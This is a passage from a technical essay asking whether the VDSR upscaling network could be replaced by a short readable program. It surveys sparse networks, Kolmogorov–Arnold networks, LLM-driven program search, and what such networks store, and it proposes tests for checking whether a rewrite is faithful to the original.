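Multiplying this out cancels the x terms outside the ReLU and leaves the other coefficients at about 1. The result is p + ReLU(x − p), which equals the larger of x and p. VDSR's ReLUs could implement similar comparisons between pixels.

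Zhang, Bi and colleagues also removed the parts that do arithmetic and retrained the network. It still found the larger number, but with a different program that copied the number directly from the input. So a program extracted from a purpose-built upscaler would explain that upscaler but not show how VDSR works. Parts with two inputs would also suit images poorly, because combining 576 pixels in pairs takes at least ten rounds.

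*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) reports similar success in extracting short programs from transformers, each trained on one synthetic task. It leaves open whether the method would work on language models, which learn many tasks at once.

### Training with very few weights

A milder change is to keep an ordinary design but set most of the weights to zero. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) did this with language models trained on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each layer and set the others to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

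The team chose 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, and deleted all the units that each task didn't need. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks of equal overall skill. The quotation-mark circuit has 12 units and nine connections. One unit detects a quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and a later step copies that record to the end of the string. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights and finds that many of the nonzero ones can be explained individually, unlike those in ordinary networks.

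Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and the team had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Neither problem would rule out a sparse VDSR. The original took four hours to train on one graphics card, so the same ratio would mean 400 to 4,000 hours on that card, or up to five and a half months. This is a rough estimate because the ratio comes from language models.

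If only one weight in a hundred remained nonzero, a middle channel would depend on about six numbers instead of 576, which is few enough for symbolic regression. The network would probably need more channels to make up for the lost weights. In the OpenAI experiments, widening a model while holding the number of nonzero weights fixed made it both more capable and easier to interpret.

However, a sparse upscaler trained from scratch would be a different network from VDSR. To connect a sparse model to an existing one, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained "bridges", which translate the internal values of one model into those of the other at each layer. In an early test, they changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to write a single quotation mark where a double one belonged. Bridges between VDSR and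 a sparse copy would allow the same kind of test, in which changing the copy's record of an edge should change VDSR's output predictably.

### Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

An ordinary network multiplies the number on each connection by a weight. A Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN), which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *KAN*, passes it through an adjustable curve and then adds up the results. The inspiration is a theorem that sums and functions of one variable are enough to build any continuous function of several variables. Multiplication, for instance, needs only sums and squares:

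xy = ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)²

After training a KAN, a researcher can try to replace each of its curves with a familiar function, such as a square or a sine, and read off a formula. Liu, Wang and colleagues found that small KANs were accurate and easy to interpret on small scientific problems.

Later tests were less favourable. *KAN or MLP* (2024) compared KANs with ordinary networks of the same size or using the same amount of computation, and found KANs better only at representing formulas. Ordinary networks usually did better on other tasks, including computer vision. *Exploring the Limitations of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks in Classification* (2024) reports that converting KANs to formulas took a lot of manual work and lowered accuracy, because no single familiar function fitted irregular data well. *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) notes that even careful comparisons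 on solving differential equations contradict each other, partly because results depend on the type of curve used.

A KAN with the same layout as VDSR would have about 665,000 curves, and naming them all at one a minute would take over 11,000 hours. KANO, the upscaler by Li, Hong and colleagues, uses such curves in some of its modules but leaves most edges and texture to a conventional network. KANs look more useful for the reduced problem of mapping three measurements to three filter settings, where a person could inspect every curve.

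### From genetic programming to language models

All of these methods start from a network's internals. Search software can instead generate complete programs and test what they do. Genetic programming, the subject of a 1992 book by John Koza, represents a program as a tree of operations. It keeps the best trees, swaps branches between them, makes random changes and repeats. The symbolic regression programs above work in much the same way.

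For an image filter, the ends of the branches are pixels and the operations might be minimum, maximum and average. One tree that such a search could find is

max(min(a, b), min(max(a, b), c))

which returns the middle value of three pixels. If a, b and c are 50, 255 and 52, the result is 52, so the filter removes the bright speck. Most random changes to a tree make it worse, though, and a program as long as a good upscaler gives them many chances to do so.

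Language models make more sensible changes because they have seen a lot of code. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025), a person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores each candidate. In the loop that *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes, a language model modifies some of the better programs in a collection, the evaluator scores the results, and the best ones go back into the collection. Systems from 2026 give the model more freedom. In *AgenticEvolve* (2026), agents persist throughout the search, designing and running their own experiments.

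### Programs for restoring images

The closest experiment to an upscaler search is in ptychography, which reconstructs a microscope image from overlapping diffraction patterns. The patterns do not determine the image completely, so the software needs a regularizer, a step that pushes the result towards plausible images. Yin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Algorithm Discovery for Ptychography via Evolutionary LLM Reasoning*, had OpenAI's o3 model write regularizers in Python. Their system, Ptychi-Evolve, tested each one, gave the model the results and prompted it for new, adjusted or combined versions. The table compares the best regularizer for each sample with no regularizer.

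| Sample | Programs | Hours | PSNR gain (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chip, X-ray | 100 | 16.5 | 8.3 |
| Protein, simulated electron microscope | 147 | 29.5 | 3.2 |
| Two-layer object, simulated X-ray | 97 | 10.5 | 8.0 |

These gains are not comparable with VDSR's 3.87 dB over bicubic interpolation, because the problem and the baseline are different. For the chip, the team had no true image to compare with, so they used a reconstruction that had run for much longer. The method without a regularizer gradually caught up when it ran longer, so part of that gain is speed.

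The best chip program measures the direction of edges with a structure tensor, the same kind of 2×2 matrix that RAISR uses. It uses those directions to smooth the image, then finds and removes the repeating grid pattern left by the scan. Most of its components are textbook techniques, and the language model's contribution was choosing and combining them.

*CVEvolve* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to other scientific images, with tasks such as aligning X-ray pictures and outlining features. Because the search can overfit by exploiting quirks of the test images, a separate agent scores each candidate on images the main agent never sees. In the paper's experiments, these hidden scores helped identify programs that worked better on new data than later, over-optimised ones.

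Neither project tried to enlarge ordinary photographs, and there seems to be no published score for a language model's attempt to do so.

### True images or the network as the target

Both projects scored programs by the quality of their results. An upscaler search of this kind would compare each candidate's output with the true image, and the best it could show is a quality match. To imitate VDSR, the evaluator has to compare the candidate's output with VDSR's output instead. The choice can change which program wins. Take two candidates:

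| Candidate | PSNR against true images | PSNR against VDSR's output |
|---|---|---|
| A | 37.6 dB | 41 dB |
| B | 37.4 dB | 50 dB |

A search that selects for image quality keeps program A, which scores higher than VDSR's 37.53 dB on Set5, although its output typically differs from VDSR's by 2.3 grey levels. Program B typically differs by only 0.8 grey levels, so a search that selects for imitation of VDSR keeps B instead.

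Language models have already written programs that imitate parts of a network. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) does this for attention heads, the parts of a language model that determine which earlier words to draw on. A language model looks at examples of what a head does and writes Python programs to reproduce it. The method ranks the programs for each head and puts the best one into the network in its place. Programs could replace a substantial fraction of the heads without much change in the network's behaviour. Replacing one part at a time reveals more about the mechanism than matching the final output does, because each program has to produce values that the rest of the network can use.

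The same approach could work for VDSR's channels. The investigator would show a language model patches that activate a channel strongly, weakly or not at all, and have it write a function that predicts the activation. The investigator would then replace the channel with the function and measure the change in VDSR's output.

Another use is to improve the rule that selects a filter. In *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models*, Poesia and Sampaio (2025) had language models write short functions that each measure one property of the input, then trained decision trees on those measurements. The trees were often competitive with neural networks on chess positions, images and text, although the image task was classification. In an upscaler, such functions could supplement the measurements of angle, strength and coherence. For example, a function might measure the distance to the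 next parallel edge, which would help with rows of windows.

### How much of the gain is tuning

A search can also raise its score without finding a better method. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined 121 runs of four systems on mathematical and programming tasks. The most common type of change was adjusting numerical constants. On the mathematical tasks, the typical best program was 1.33 times as long as the starting program and had 1.70 times as many constants.

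The team then took programs from the middle of the runs and tuned only their constants, with 24 tests each. In 13 of 15 cases, this matched or beat the best score of the entire run. An upscaler search could therefore use the language model only to change the steps and fit the constants with a conventional procedure. This would also make it easier to track how many constants are fitted.

Overfitting was common too. When the team rescored the programming solutions on hidden tests, two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems. An upscaler search that used only Set5's five pictures would be very vulnerable to overfitting.

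Repeating a successful step with the same prompt almost never gave the same program, although the new program typically recovered about three quarters of the score. Two searches for a program that imitates VDSR might also end with different programs.

### When searched code is unreadable

Code that a search produces may be no easier to understand than a network's weights. *ResearchEVO* (2026) makes this objection to AlphaEvolve's faster method for multiplying matrices, which consists of numerical coefficients "whose optimality no human can explain". The paper presents a rival system, so the comparison may be biased, but the example is fair because anyone can check that the coefficients work without learning why they do.

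An upscaler search would run into this problem quickly. If agreement with VDSR is the only goal, a program that contains all of VDSR's weights gets a perfect score. The evaluator has to forbid or penalize this. Suppose it deducts 0.01 dB for every fitted constant. A formula with nine constants loses 0.09 dB, while RAISR's table of 104,544 loses 1,045 dB, which rules it out. The evaluator would also have to count digits, because one very long constant can encode many short ones.

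Symbolic regression already weighs length against accuracy. Cranmer and colleagues chose the formula with the largest proportional drop in error for the complexity it added. Zhang, Bi and colleagues found that oversized networks gave longer programs with duplicated steps, and that a mild penalty on the output weights removed much of the duplication. AlphaEvolve can instead use length to help keep its collection of programs varied. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) lists program length and code complexity among the measures used for this purpose, but this use does not by itself favour short programs.

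Short code can still be hard to follow, as the 557-line version of hqx shows. Readability also depends on which intermediate quantities a program calculates. Michaud and colleagues print two programs that MIPS extracted from a network trained to add the last five numbers in a list. The first was extracted without simplifying the weights. Its variables start at 198, −11, −3, 483 and 0, and it updates them with lines such as "next_a = -b+c+190". The second stores the last five numbers and adds them. Both programs have five variables and nearly the same number of lines, but only the second is easy to follow.

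A language model can give every variable a sensible name, but the name helps only if it is accurate. A variable called "edge_strength" might also respond to noise. An investigator can check whether its value stays low when the program is given noise without edges. Scientists who can judge an idea in their own field may also need help connecting it with the generated code and its scores. They are among the intended users of *EvoMaestro* (2026), an interface for people who supervise these searches.

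### Can a reader predict what the program does?

The most direct test of a program's readability is whether someone who has studied it can predict its behaviour on new inputs. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues ran this test on a circuit that determines whether to close a Python list with one bracket or two. The circuit measures nesting depth by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the network close a nested list with too few brackets. It did, and long lists caused the same error in ordinary networks of similar ability.

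Researchers could test an upscaler by giving one group of readers its code and another group only examples of its output, then asking both to predict how the program handles new patches, such as whether it sharpens a faint line or blurs it away. If the first group does no better, reading the code didn't help, however short the code is. With the three-pixel network, readers of the four cases could predict what happens to a falling row, while people who had seen only rising rows would probably guess wrong.

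## How much of the network is method and how much is stored knowledge of images

Whether a short program can match VDSR depends on what the network's 665,921 constants encode. They might hold thousands of separate facts about what images look like, such as how bricks are spaced or how hair falls across a forehead. A short program couldn't contain all these facts, so it would score worse than VDSR however good its rules were. Or most of the constants might carry out a general method, such as continuing each edge in the direction it already runs, that a program could express much more briefly.

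RAISR's method is a set of hand-written steps, and its knowledge of images is stored in a separate table of filters. VDSR's learned weights contain both, so we can only infer the split from indirect evidence.

### The average of all plausible images

The training goal limits what a network needs to know. Suppose that, given the small image, a pixel x of the large image could have several values, with mean m. For any guess g, the expected squared error is

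E[(x − g)²] = E[(x − m)²] + (m − g)²

There is no cross term because x − m averages to zero. The first term doesn't depend on the guess, so the best guess is m. The same holds for every pixel, so training on squared error pushes a network's output toward the average of all large images that fit the small one, weighted by their probability. Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2026), in *An analytic theory of convolutional neural network inverse problems solvers*, call the first term irreducible. The second term measures how far a real network's output is from that average.

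Take a row of three small pixels, 50, 125 and 200, each the average of two large ones. Suppose the outer pairs are flat. The middle pair is either 50, 200 (a clean edge) with probability 80%, or 200, 50 (a bright line next to a dark one) with probability 20%. The average of the two candidates is 80, 170, so the ideal network outputs 50, 50, 80, 170, 200, 200. This is a blurred ramp that matches neither candidate, but it has the lowest expected error:

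| Output for the middle pair | Expected squared error, both pixels |
|---|---|
| Always 80, 170 | 7,200 |
| Always 50, 200 | 9,000 |
| At random, 50, 200 in 80% of cases and 200, 50 in the rest | 14,400 |

The random choice produces edges and lines exactly as often as they occur in real images, so its results would look completely natural. However, its squared error is twice that of the average, which is 3 dB worse. Yochai Blau and Tomer Michaeli proved in 2018 that this conflict between realism and accuracy is general, and called it the perception-distortion trade-off. An upscaler that is already as accurate as possible for its level of realism can become more realistic only by becoming less accurate.

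Contests now treat the two goals separately. *The Fourth Challenge on Image Super-Resolution (×4) at NTIRE 2026* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one track ranked by PSNR and another ranked by a score for visual realism.

### Why realistic upscalers need to know more

Adversarial and diffusion upscalers are trained to produce realistic images. An adversarial, or GAN-based, upscaler learns to avoid blurred averages of the plausible images, because the network it trains against would detect them. A diffusion upscaler starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps, guided by the small image.

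In a patch of distant grass, thousands of arrangements of blades fit the same small image, and their average is a nearly smooth green. VDSR can output that green without storing what a blade looks like, but a realistic upscaler has to pick one arrangement and draw the blades. VDSR still needs some knowledge of images, because the average depends on how common each arrangement is, but much of the detail cancels out. VDSR is therefore a better candidate for a short program than the GAN-based photo models of waifu2x.

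A diffusion model also relies on averages. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, give the relation

direction of increasing probability = (average clean image − noisy image) / σ²

where σ is the noise level and the average is over all clean images that could lie behind the noisy one. A denoising network estimates that average at each step. To generate realistic images, it has to do this well at every noise level, from almost pure noise down to almost none, which is a much broader task than VDSR's. But each step has the same kind of target as VDSR, so research on what denoisers store is relevant to VDSR too.

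### Quality and the number of constants

If VDSR's advantage came mostly from stored facts, networks with far fewer constants should do much worse. The table shows results that Navarrete Michelini and colleagues collected for twofold enlargement of the comics in Manga109. Bicubic interpolation scores 30.84 dB.

| Network | Constants (millions) | PSNR (dB) | Gain over bicubic (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
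| FSRCNN | 0.01 | 36.62 | 5.78 |
| SRCNN | 0.06 | 35.72 | 4.88 |
| MSLapSRN | 0.22 | 37.78 | 6.94 |
| VDSR | 0.67 | 37.16 | 6.32 |
| D-DBPN | 5.95 | 39.10 | 8.26 |
| EDSR | 40.7 | 39.10 | 8.26 |

FSRCNN achieves 91% of VDSR's gain with about 10,000 constants. The number of constants doubles twelve times between FSRCNN and EDSR, and each doubling adds about 0.2 dB on average. A compact method followed by a long list of less and less useful facts about images would produce this pattern.

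The number of constants is a poor measure of knowledge, though. FSRCNN beats SRCNN with about a sixth as many, MSLapSRN beats VDSR with a third, and D-DBPN equals EDSR with a seventh. Design and training also matter, and many of the constants in the larger networks are unnecessary for the score.

The slow improvement among the larger networks need not come from stored facts. EDSR's lead over VDSR is 2.16 dB on the buildings of Urban100 but only 0.42 dB on the varied photographs of BSDS100. If EDSR's extra constants mainly held facts about many kinds of object, we might expect its lead to be larger on the varied photographs. Buildings have rows of similar windows, so a network can improve them by carrying detail from one part of the picture to another, which requires a method rather than stored facts. This is only weak evidence, because the varied photographs may also contain more detail that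 no upscaler can recover, which would limit EDSR's lead there.

### The smallest competitive networks

Recent contests give a better idea of how few constants are enough. Entries in the 2025 NTIRE contest for efficient upscaling had to reach about 27 dB, and Ren and colleagues report that the baseline scored 27.01 dB with 276,000 constants. A year later, the smallest qualifying network reached the same score with 38,000 (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2026, *The Eleventh NTIRE 2026 Efficient Super-Resolution Challenge Report*). An entry with 674,000 constants, about as many as VDSR, reached only 27.06 dB, while one with 353,000 reached 27.22 dB. The contest gave no credit for exceeding the threshold, so these results show how small a network of this quality can be, but not how much a larger one could gain.

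Several teams pruned a larger network by removing channels, then used distillation to train the smaller network to imitate the original. The PKDSR team cut the last part of a network from 32 channels to 28 and then to 24, retraining each time. It trained the smaller network to match both the original network's output and the true image, weighting the two errors equally. The result had 144,000 constants and scored 27.00 dB. The team observed that the outputs stayed "structurally similar" after pruning, but for a hand-written replacement, the agreement with the original network's output would need to be measured.

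Some teams trained several parallel branches of filters, then merged them into a single 3×3 filter that gives the same output. The extra constants helped with training, but the finished network didn't need them. Some of VDSR's constants may also have been useful mainly during training.

### An upper limit on stored knowledge

A network can't store more information than its constants can hold. At 16 bits each, the 38,000 constants of the smallest 2026 entry would take up 76 kilobytes. That is room for fewer than a thousand uncompressed 9×9 patches of grey levels, so the network can't be working from a large library of image fragments. It could still hold a thousand facts of about 600 bits each. Quantisation, which stores each constant with fewer bits, lowers the limit if the network still scores about as well. At 8 bits per constant, the limit would be 38 kilobytes.

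VDSR was not entered in these contests, but ShiftLUT roughly matches its quality at fourfold enlargement with 104 kilobytes of tables, while VDSR's file is 26 times larger. So most of the information in VDSR's file is unnecessary for matching its quality. Reproducing VDSR's exact output, including its mistakes, might require more of that information.

### A small network can still be unreadable

In catid's *TinySR*, a blog post with logs from May 2023, the developer publishes every layer of an upscaler with 28,288 constants. On crops from Urban100 it scores 1.79 dB above bicubic interpolation at twofold enlargement. The network works in four steps:

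1. It rearranges each 2×2 block of colour pixels into 12 channels, which halves the width and height.
2. A 3×3 convolution turns these into 32 channels.
3. Two rounds of small filters process the channels, and another layer mixes the result with the channels from step 2.
4. Two more convolutions enlarge the result to the final size.

In step 3, catid replaced ordinary 3×3 convolutions with pairs of simpler ones. The first in each pair filters each channel separately, and the second mixes the channels without using neighbouring pixels. For 32 channels, each pair needs 1,312 weights instead of 9,216, and catid found the loss of quality imperceptible.

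The whole network fits in one diagram, and catid explains why each layer is there. But the diagram doesn't show what the 32 channels measure, and one layer in step 4 contains 18,432 of the weights.

Shrinking a network may make it harder to read, because with fewer channels, each one may have to serve several purposes. The smallest 2026 entry has 18 channels, and its blocks combine local filtering with two forms of attention, which rescale values according to the rest of the picture. It has few constants, but its steps are more intricate than VDSR's.

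### What denoisers learn from different images

Another approach is to change the training images and see what stays the same. Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained pairs of denoisers on sets of photographs with no images in common, then had both denoisers in each pair generate an image from the same random noise. Networks trained on up to 100 images each reproduced images from their own training sets. When each network was trained on 100,000 faces, the two in a pair generated new faces that were nearly identical to each other. The main experiments used a U-Net with 7.6 million constants, but BF-CNN, the bias-free version of DnCNN, gave similar results and is about as large as VDSR. Two copies trained on 20,000 small bedroom pictures each also generated nearly identical images.

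With enough training data, these networks store very little about particular images. If VDSR behaves the same way, the function it computes depends mostly on the general properties of photographs, and a VDSR trained on different photographs would compute nearly the same one. That is encouraging for anyone looking for a principled program, but VDSR could still store a large number of facts. Both networks in a pair were trained on faces, so both could have learned the same thousand facts about them.

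The agreement was also imperfect, since some pairs produced different images from the same noise. *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (2026) studies simple linear denoisers trained on separate halves of a dataset. At low noise, their outputs differed in fine detail, which an upscaler has to supply.

However, fine detail may take less data to learn. Kadkhodaie and colleagues found that the number of training images needed did not grow in proportion to image size. They connect this with earlier evidence that fine detail is easier to learn once the coarse content is known. That evidence may apply to upscalers, which are always given the coarse content.

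### Waves that follow the edges

Kadkhodaie and colleagues froze the trained denoisers and split each one's effective filters into patterns, as Mohan and colleagues had done. The patterns were waves that ran along the contours of the picture and across its smooth areas. The denoisers kept the coarse waves and suppressed the finer ones. Kadkhodaie and colleagues call this set of patterns a geometry-adaptive harmonic basis.

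If a pattern has strength c in the clean image and the noise level is σ, the ideal fraction of it to keep is c² / (c² + σ²). With σ = 10, that is 90% for a pattern of strength 30 and 20% for one of strength 5. A program would have to estimate c from the noisy image, but a person can understand the rule.

In two experiments, the networks used these waves even when they were the wrong tool:

- One set of training images showed a single disk, described completely by five numbers: two for position, one for size and two for brightness. At low noise, an ideal denoiser would keep only five patterns. The network found those five but also kept extra waves along the edge of the disk and in the background, which let some noise through.
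- Another set contained faces with their pixels shuffled, using the same shuffle every time. An ideal denoiser could simply unshuffle them, so the task was no harder in principle, but the network did much worse than on ordinary faces.

A network that had only absorbed facts from its training images should have succeeded at both tasks. These failures are good evidence that convolutional networks have a built-in method that assumes nearby pixels belong together and images consist of smooth areas and contours. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) found further support for such waves in convolutional networks but not in a transformer, so the idea may apply to VDSR and upconv_7 but not to waifu2x's attention-based swin_unet models.

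Nobody can yet turn this description into code, because Kadkhodaie and colleagues don't formally define the family of waves. They only presume that the waves come from the convolutions and that the ReLUs bend them to fit the picture. *Elucidating the representation of images within an unconditional diffusion model denoiser* (Kadkhodaie, Mallat and Simoncelli, 2025) also provides evidence of knowledge about content, in a U-Net trained only to remove noise from varied photographs. Each picture activated a small subset of the channels in the U-Net's middle block, and pictures with similar channel averages tended to have similar subjects. VDSR has no such block, and each of its output pixels depends on a smaller area of the image, so it may contain less of this knowledge.

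### A formula that consults the training images

*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) separates method from knowledge more clearly. It starts with the question of why real diffusion models produce new images, when a denoiser that perfectly minimised its training error could only lead to copies of its training images.

They explained this with two limits on convolutional networks. Each output pixel depends only on a nearby patch, and the network applies the same calculation everywhere. The best denoiser under these limits has an exact formula. In the version that Nguyen and colleagues use for noise removal, each output pixel is

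Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(−dᵢ² / 2σ²)

The sum runs over every patch of every training image. For patch i, cᵢ is the central pixel and dᵢ² is the total squared difference between patch i and the noisy patch.

Suppose the noisy patch is (60, 110, 190) and the only two training patches are (50, 50, 200) and (50, 200, 200). The squared differences are 3,800 and 8,300. With σ = 50, the weights are 71% and 29%, so the new central pixel is 0.71 × 50 + 0.29 × 200, or about 93. With σ = 10, the closer patch gets practically all the weight and the result is 50.

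Kamb and Ganguli illustrate the consequences with two training images, one all black and one all white. With 3×3 patches, the formula can generate an enormous number of images from these two, because it can produce any black-and-white image in which every pixel has the majority colour of its patch. This includes stripes two pixels wide, but not stripes one pixel wide.

They measured how the patch size in trained networks shrinks as the noise decreases and put those sizes into the formula. They then gave the formula and the network the same starting noise and compared the resulting images. For the best network on each of four sets of small images, the formula typically explained 94% to 96% of the variation in the network's output. It also predicted some of the network's mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. For a network with attention, the formula explained 77% of the variation.

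This formula is the closest anyone has come to a readable account of what a trained image network outputs. The method takes only a few lines, but the stored knowledge takes far more space. Nguyen and colleagues' main experiments used 10,000 training images of 32×32 pixels, so the formula compares each noisy patch with 10.24 million patches from those images. The networks had about 4 million constants, or 13% of the number of values in the training images, and ran about 175 times faster than the formula, so they had compressed the patches in some way that it doesn't describe.

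### How far the formula could explain VDSR

The formula of Nguyen and colleagues applies to any linear way of degrading an image, including shrinking it. They tested it on noise removal, deblurring, filling in missing areas and MRI scans. Agreement with the trained networks was generally 25 dB or better. At 25 dB the typical difference is about 14 grey levels. That may be good when the input is very noisy, but it would be useless for VDSR, because bicubic interpolation already comes within about 4 levels of VDSR's output on Set5, by the same rough estimate as for RAISR's table.

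VDSR would also be a difficult case, because the formula agreed less well with the networks when patches were large or noise was low. VDSR depends on 24×24 blocks, and a new block of that size would rarely be close to any in the training set. Its input also has no added noise, and as noise approaches zero, the formula copies the central pixel of the best-matching patch. Nguyen and colleagues found that averaging the formula over small random changes to the input improved agreement by 1 to 3 dB, so the networks interpolate between known patches more smoothly than the formula does, and this interpolation may be most of VDSR's method.

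The formula resembles non-local means, a hand-written method from 2005 that removes noise by averaging similar patches from the picture itself. If the formula also used patches from the picture instead of training patches, it would not need to store anything. In the earlier test on five pictures, a method that searches the same picture for similar patches seemed to recover a useful part of the gain.

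A summary of the training images might also be enough. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that a Wiener filter, the best fixed linear filter for a given set of images, predicted trained networks better than recent formulas of this kind. The most accurate account so far combined the filter's information about which pixels matter with Kamb and Ganguli's formula. A Wiener filter needs only the covariance, which measures how strongly each pair of pixels varies together. If the covariance depends only on the offset between the two pixels, a 24×24 block needs 1,105 numbers. However, a fixed filter can't adapt to edges. The survey also describes networks as close to this simple model at moderate and high noise, whereas VDSR's input is clean.

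Papers also disagree about how much the network's design matters. *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (2026) describes separately trained diffusion models as producing nearly identical images even when their designs differ. *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026) found that slight changes to a U-Net led to different images from the same starting noise, and concludes that neither image statistics nor locality is a sufficient explanation. That experiment used only 1,000 faces, and Kadkhodaie and colleagues found that networks still partly memorise at that number, so the two results may be compatible. *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026) asks whether a theory could describe the training data with only a few parameters. Whether a short program could replace VDSR depends on much the same question.

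### Drawings and photographs

Anime art, waifu2x's original subject, has clean lines and flat colours, so upscaling it plausibly requires less stored knowledge than upscaling photographs. Nobody seems to have measured this directly, but the scores from Navarrete Michelini and colleagues allow a rough comparison at twofold enlargement.

| | BSDS100 (photographs) | Manga109 (comics) |
|---|---|---|
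| Typical error of bicubic interpolation (grey levels) | 8.5 | 7.3 |
| Typical error of EDSR (grey levels) | 6.2 | 2.8 |
| Share of EDSR's gain in dB that FSRCNN achieves | 71% | 70% |

Upscalers can recover much more of a drawing than of a photograph. EDSR removes 61% of bicubic interpolation's typical error on comics and 27% on photographs. But FSRCNN, with 10,000 constants, achieves about the same share of the available gain on both, so these results don't suggest that drawings need fewer constants.

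Navarrete Michelini and colleagues trained their upscaler on photographs of general natural scenes. It beat bicubic interpolation by 2.43 dB on the photographs in BSDS100 and by 7.08 dB on comics. Knowledge of fur or foliage would help little with ink lines, so most of the gain on comics probably comes from a general method for edges and lines.

Mathematicians have also studied an idealised version of such drawings, in which smooth areas meet along smooth contours. A near-optimal hand-designed method for denoising these images uses bandlets, which are waves that follow the contours. Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained denoisers on such images and found that they used patterns similar to bandlets, and that their error fell at close to the best possible rate as the noise decreased. For simple drawings, a trained network therefore does much the same thing as a designed method, at least in noise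 removal. Real anime frames fit the idealised description less well because they also contain hatching, gradients and painted backgrounds.

A direct test would be to train the same series of networks, from 10,000 constants upwards, once on drawings and once on photographs. If the scores for drawings levelled off at a smaller network size, waifu2x's drawing model would be a better candidate for a short program than VDSR.

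## How to test whether the rewritten program is the same algorithm

A short program that scores as well as VDSR could still use a completely different algorithm. To check, the programmer would have to compare the program's output images with VDSR's, then compare the intermediate values the two calculate.

### Agreement with the network

Suppose four neighbouring pixels all have a true value of 100. The network outputs 97, 103, 97, 103 and the program outputs 103, 97, 103, 97. Both are wrong by 3 grey levels at every pixel, so both have a PSNR of 38.6 dB against the true image. But the two outputs differ by 6 levels at every pixel, so the PSNR between them is only 32.6 dB, below the roughly 54 dB that indicates matching outputs.

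If both have a typical error e, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, their outputs typically differ by

e × √(2(1 − ρ))

VDSR's typical error on Set5 is about 3.4 levels. If the rewritten program's errors are the same size, its output will typically differ from VDSR's by 3.4 levels when the two sets of errors have a correlation of 0.5, and by 1.5 levels when the correlation is 0.9. The difference falls below half a level only when the correlation exceeds 0.989, so the program must make almost exactly the same errors as the network.

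The average can still hide large local differences. In a million-pixel picture, 100 pixels could be off by 50 levels each, and the root-mean-square difference would be only half a level if the other pixels matched. A careful tester would also record the largest differences and where in the picture they occur.

### Failures that a faithful copy must share

Pictures that the network handles badly are a better test than ordinary ones, because any good upscaler loses much of the same detail on ordinary pictures. Kim and colleagues trained versions of VDSR for different enlargement factors and tested each on all three factors. The table shows the resulting PSNR on Set5 in dB.

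| Trained for | Tested at twofold | Tested at threefold | Tested at fourfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold only | 37.10 | 30.42 | 28.43 |
| Threefold only | 30.05 | 32.89 | 28.73 |
| Fourfold only | 28.13 | 30.50 | 30.84 |
| All three | 37.06 | 33.27 | 30.95 |
| Bicubic, no training | 33.66 | 30.39 | 28.42 |

The twofold version and the version trained on all three factors score almost the same at twofold enlargement. At threefold they are 2.85 dB apart, so their outputs must differ by at least 2 grey levels. Anyone who tested only at twofold could easily mistake one for the other.

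The version trained only for threefold enlargement scores 30.05 dB at twofold, 3.61 dB below bicubic interpolation, probably because it corrects for more blur than the picture contains. A faithful copy of that version must score equally badly. A low score is not enough, because a RAISR table fitted to threefold enlargement might also over-sharpen twofold pictures. The program's errors must also match the network's at each pixel.

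The usual VDSR covers all three factors, so a tester would need other ways to make it fail. Some possibilities are:

- pictures with added noise, or shrunk with an unfamiliar blur, since VDSR trained on clean pictures shrunk in one way
- a single straight edge, rotated a few degrees at a time
- stripes that get finer until they are as narrow as the pixels
- a dimmed copy of an ordinary picture, because a program without biases would dim its output by exactly the same factor and VDSR might not
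- the outer 20 pixels of any picture, where the zeros that VDSR adds around its channels can affect the result.

Some of these inputs would never occur in normal use. A program that matches VDSR on photographs but not on stripes could still be a good replacement, but the mismatch would be evidence that it works differently.

### Fingerprints in the output

A trained classifier can look for differences that nobody thought to test. Vonderfecht and Liu (2022), in *Fingerprints of Super Resolution Networks*, enlarged 1,000 photographs with 205 upscaling networks and trained a classifier to identify which network produced each image. It was right 94.3% of the time, compared with about 0.5% for guessing.

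The researchers had trained 180 of the networks themselves, some of which differed only in the random numbers used to start training. Among these, a second classifier identified the adversarial upscalers more than 99% of the time. It identified 89.2% of the networks trained to minimise the average absolute error, a goal similar to VDSR's. People find the images from such networks very similar, so a tester cannot rely on a side-by-side comparison.

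The same method would work for a rewrite. The tester would train a classifier to tell VDSR's images from the program's, and accuracy close to 50% on new pictures would mean the classifier could not tell them apart. High accuracy would be harder to interpret, because the classifier might have picked up something trivial such as rounding. The tester could also train a second VDSR from different random numbers. If the program matches the original VDSR more closely than the second one does, it has captured something specific to the original network and not just what VDSR's training usually produces.

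### Swapping values between two inputs

Even when the rewritten program's outputs closely match the network's, the two may compute them by different steps. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) gives an example from neuroscience, using a simulated zebrafish whose true circuit is known. When models had to predict brain activity from past activity alone, standard error scores could not identify the true circuit. Predicting that nothing would change already kept the error low.

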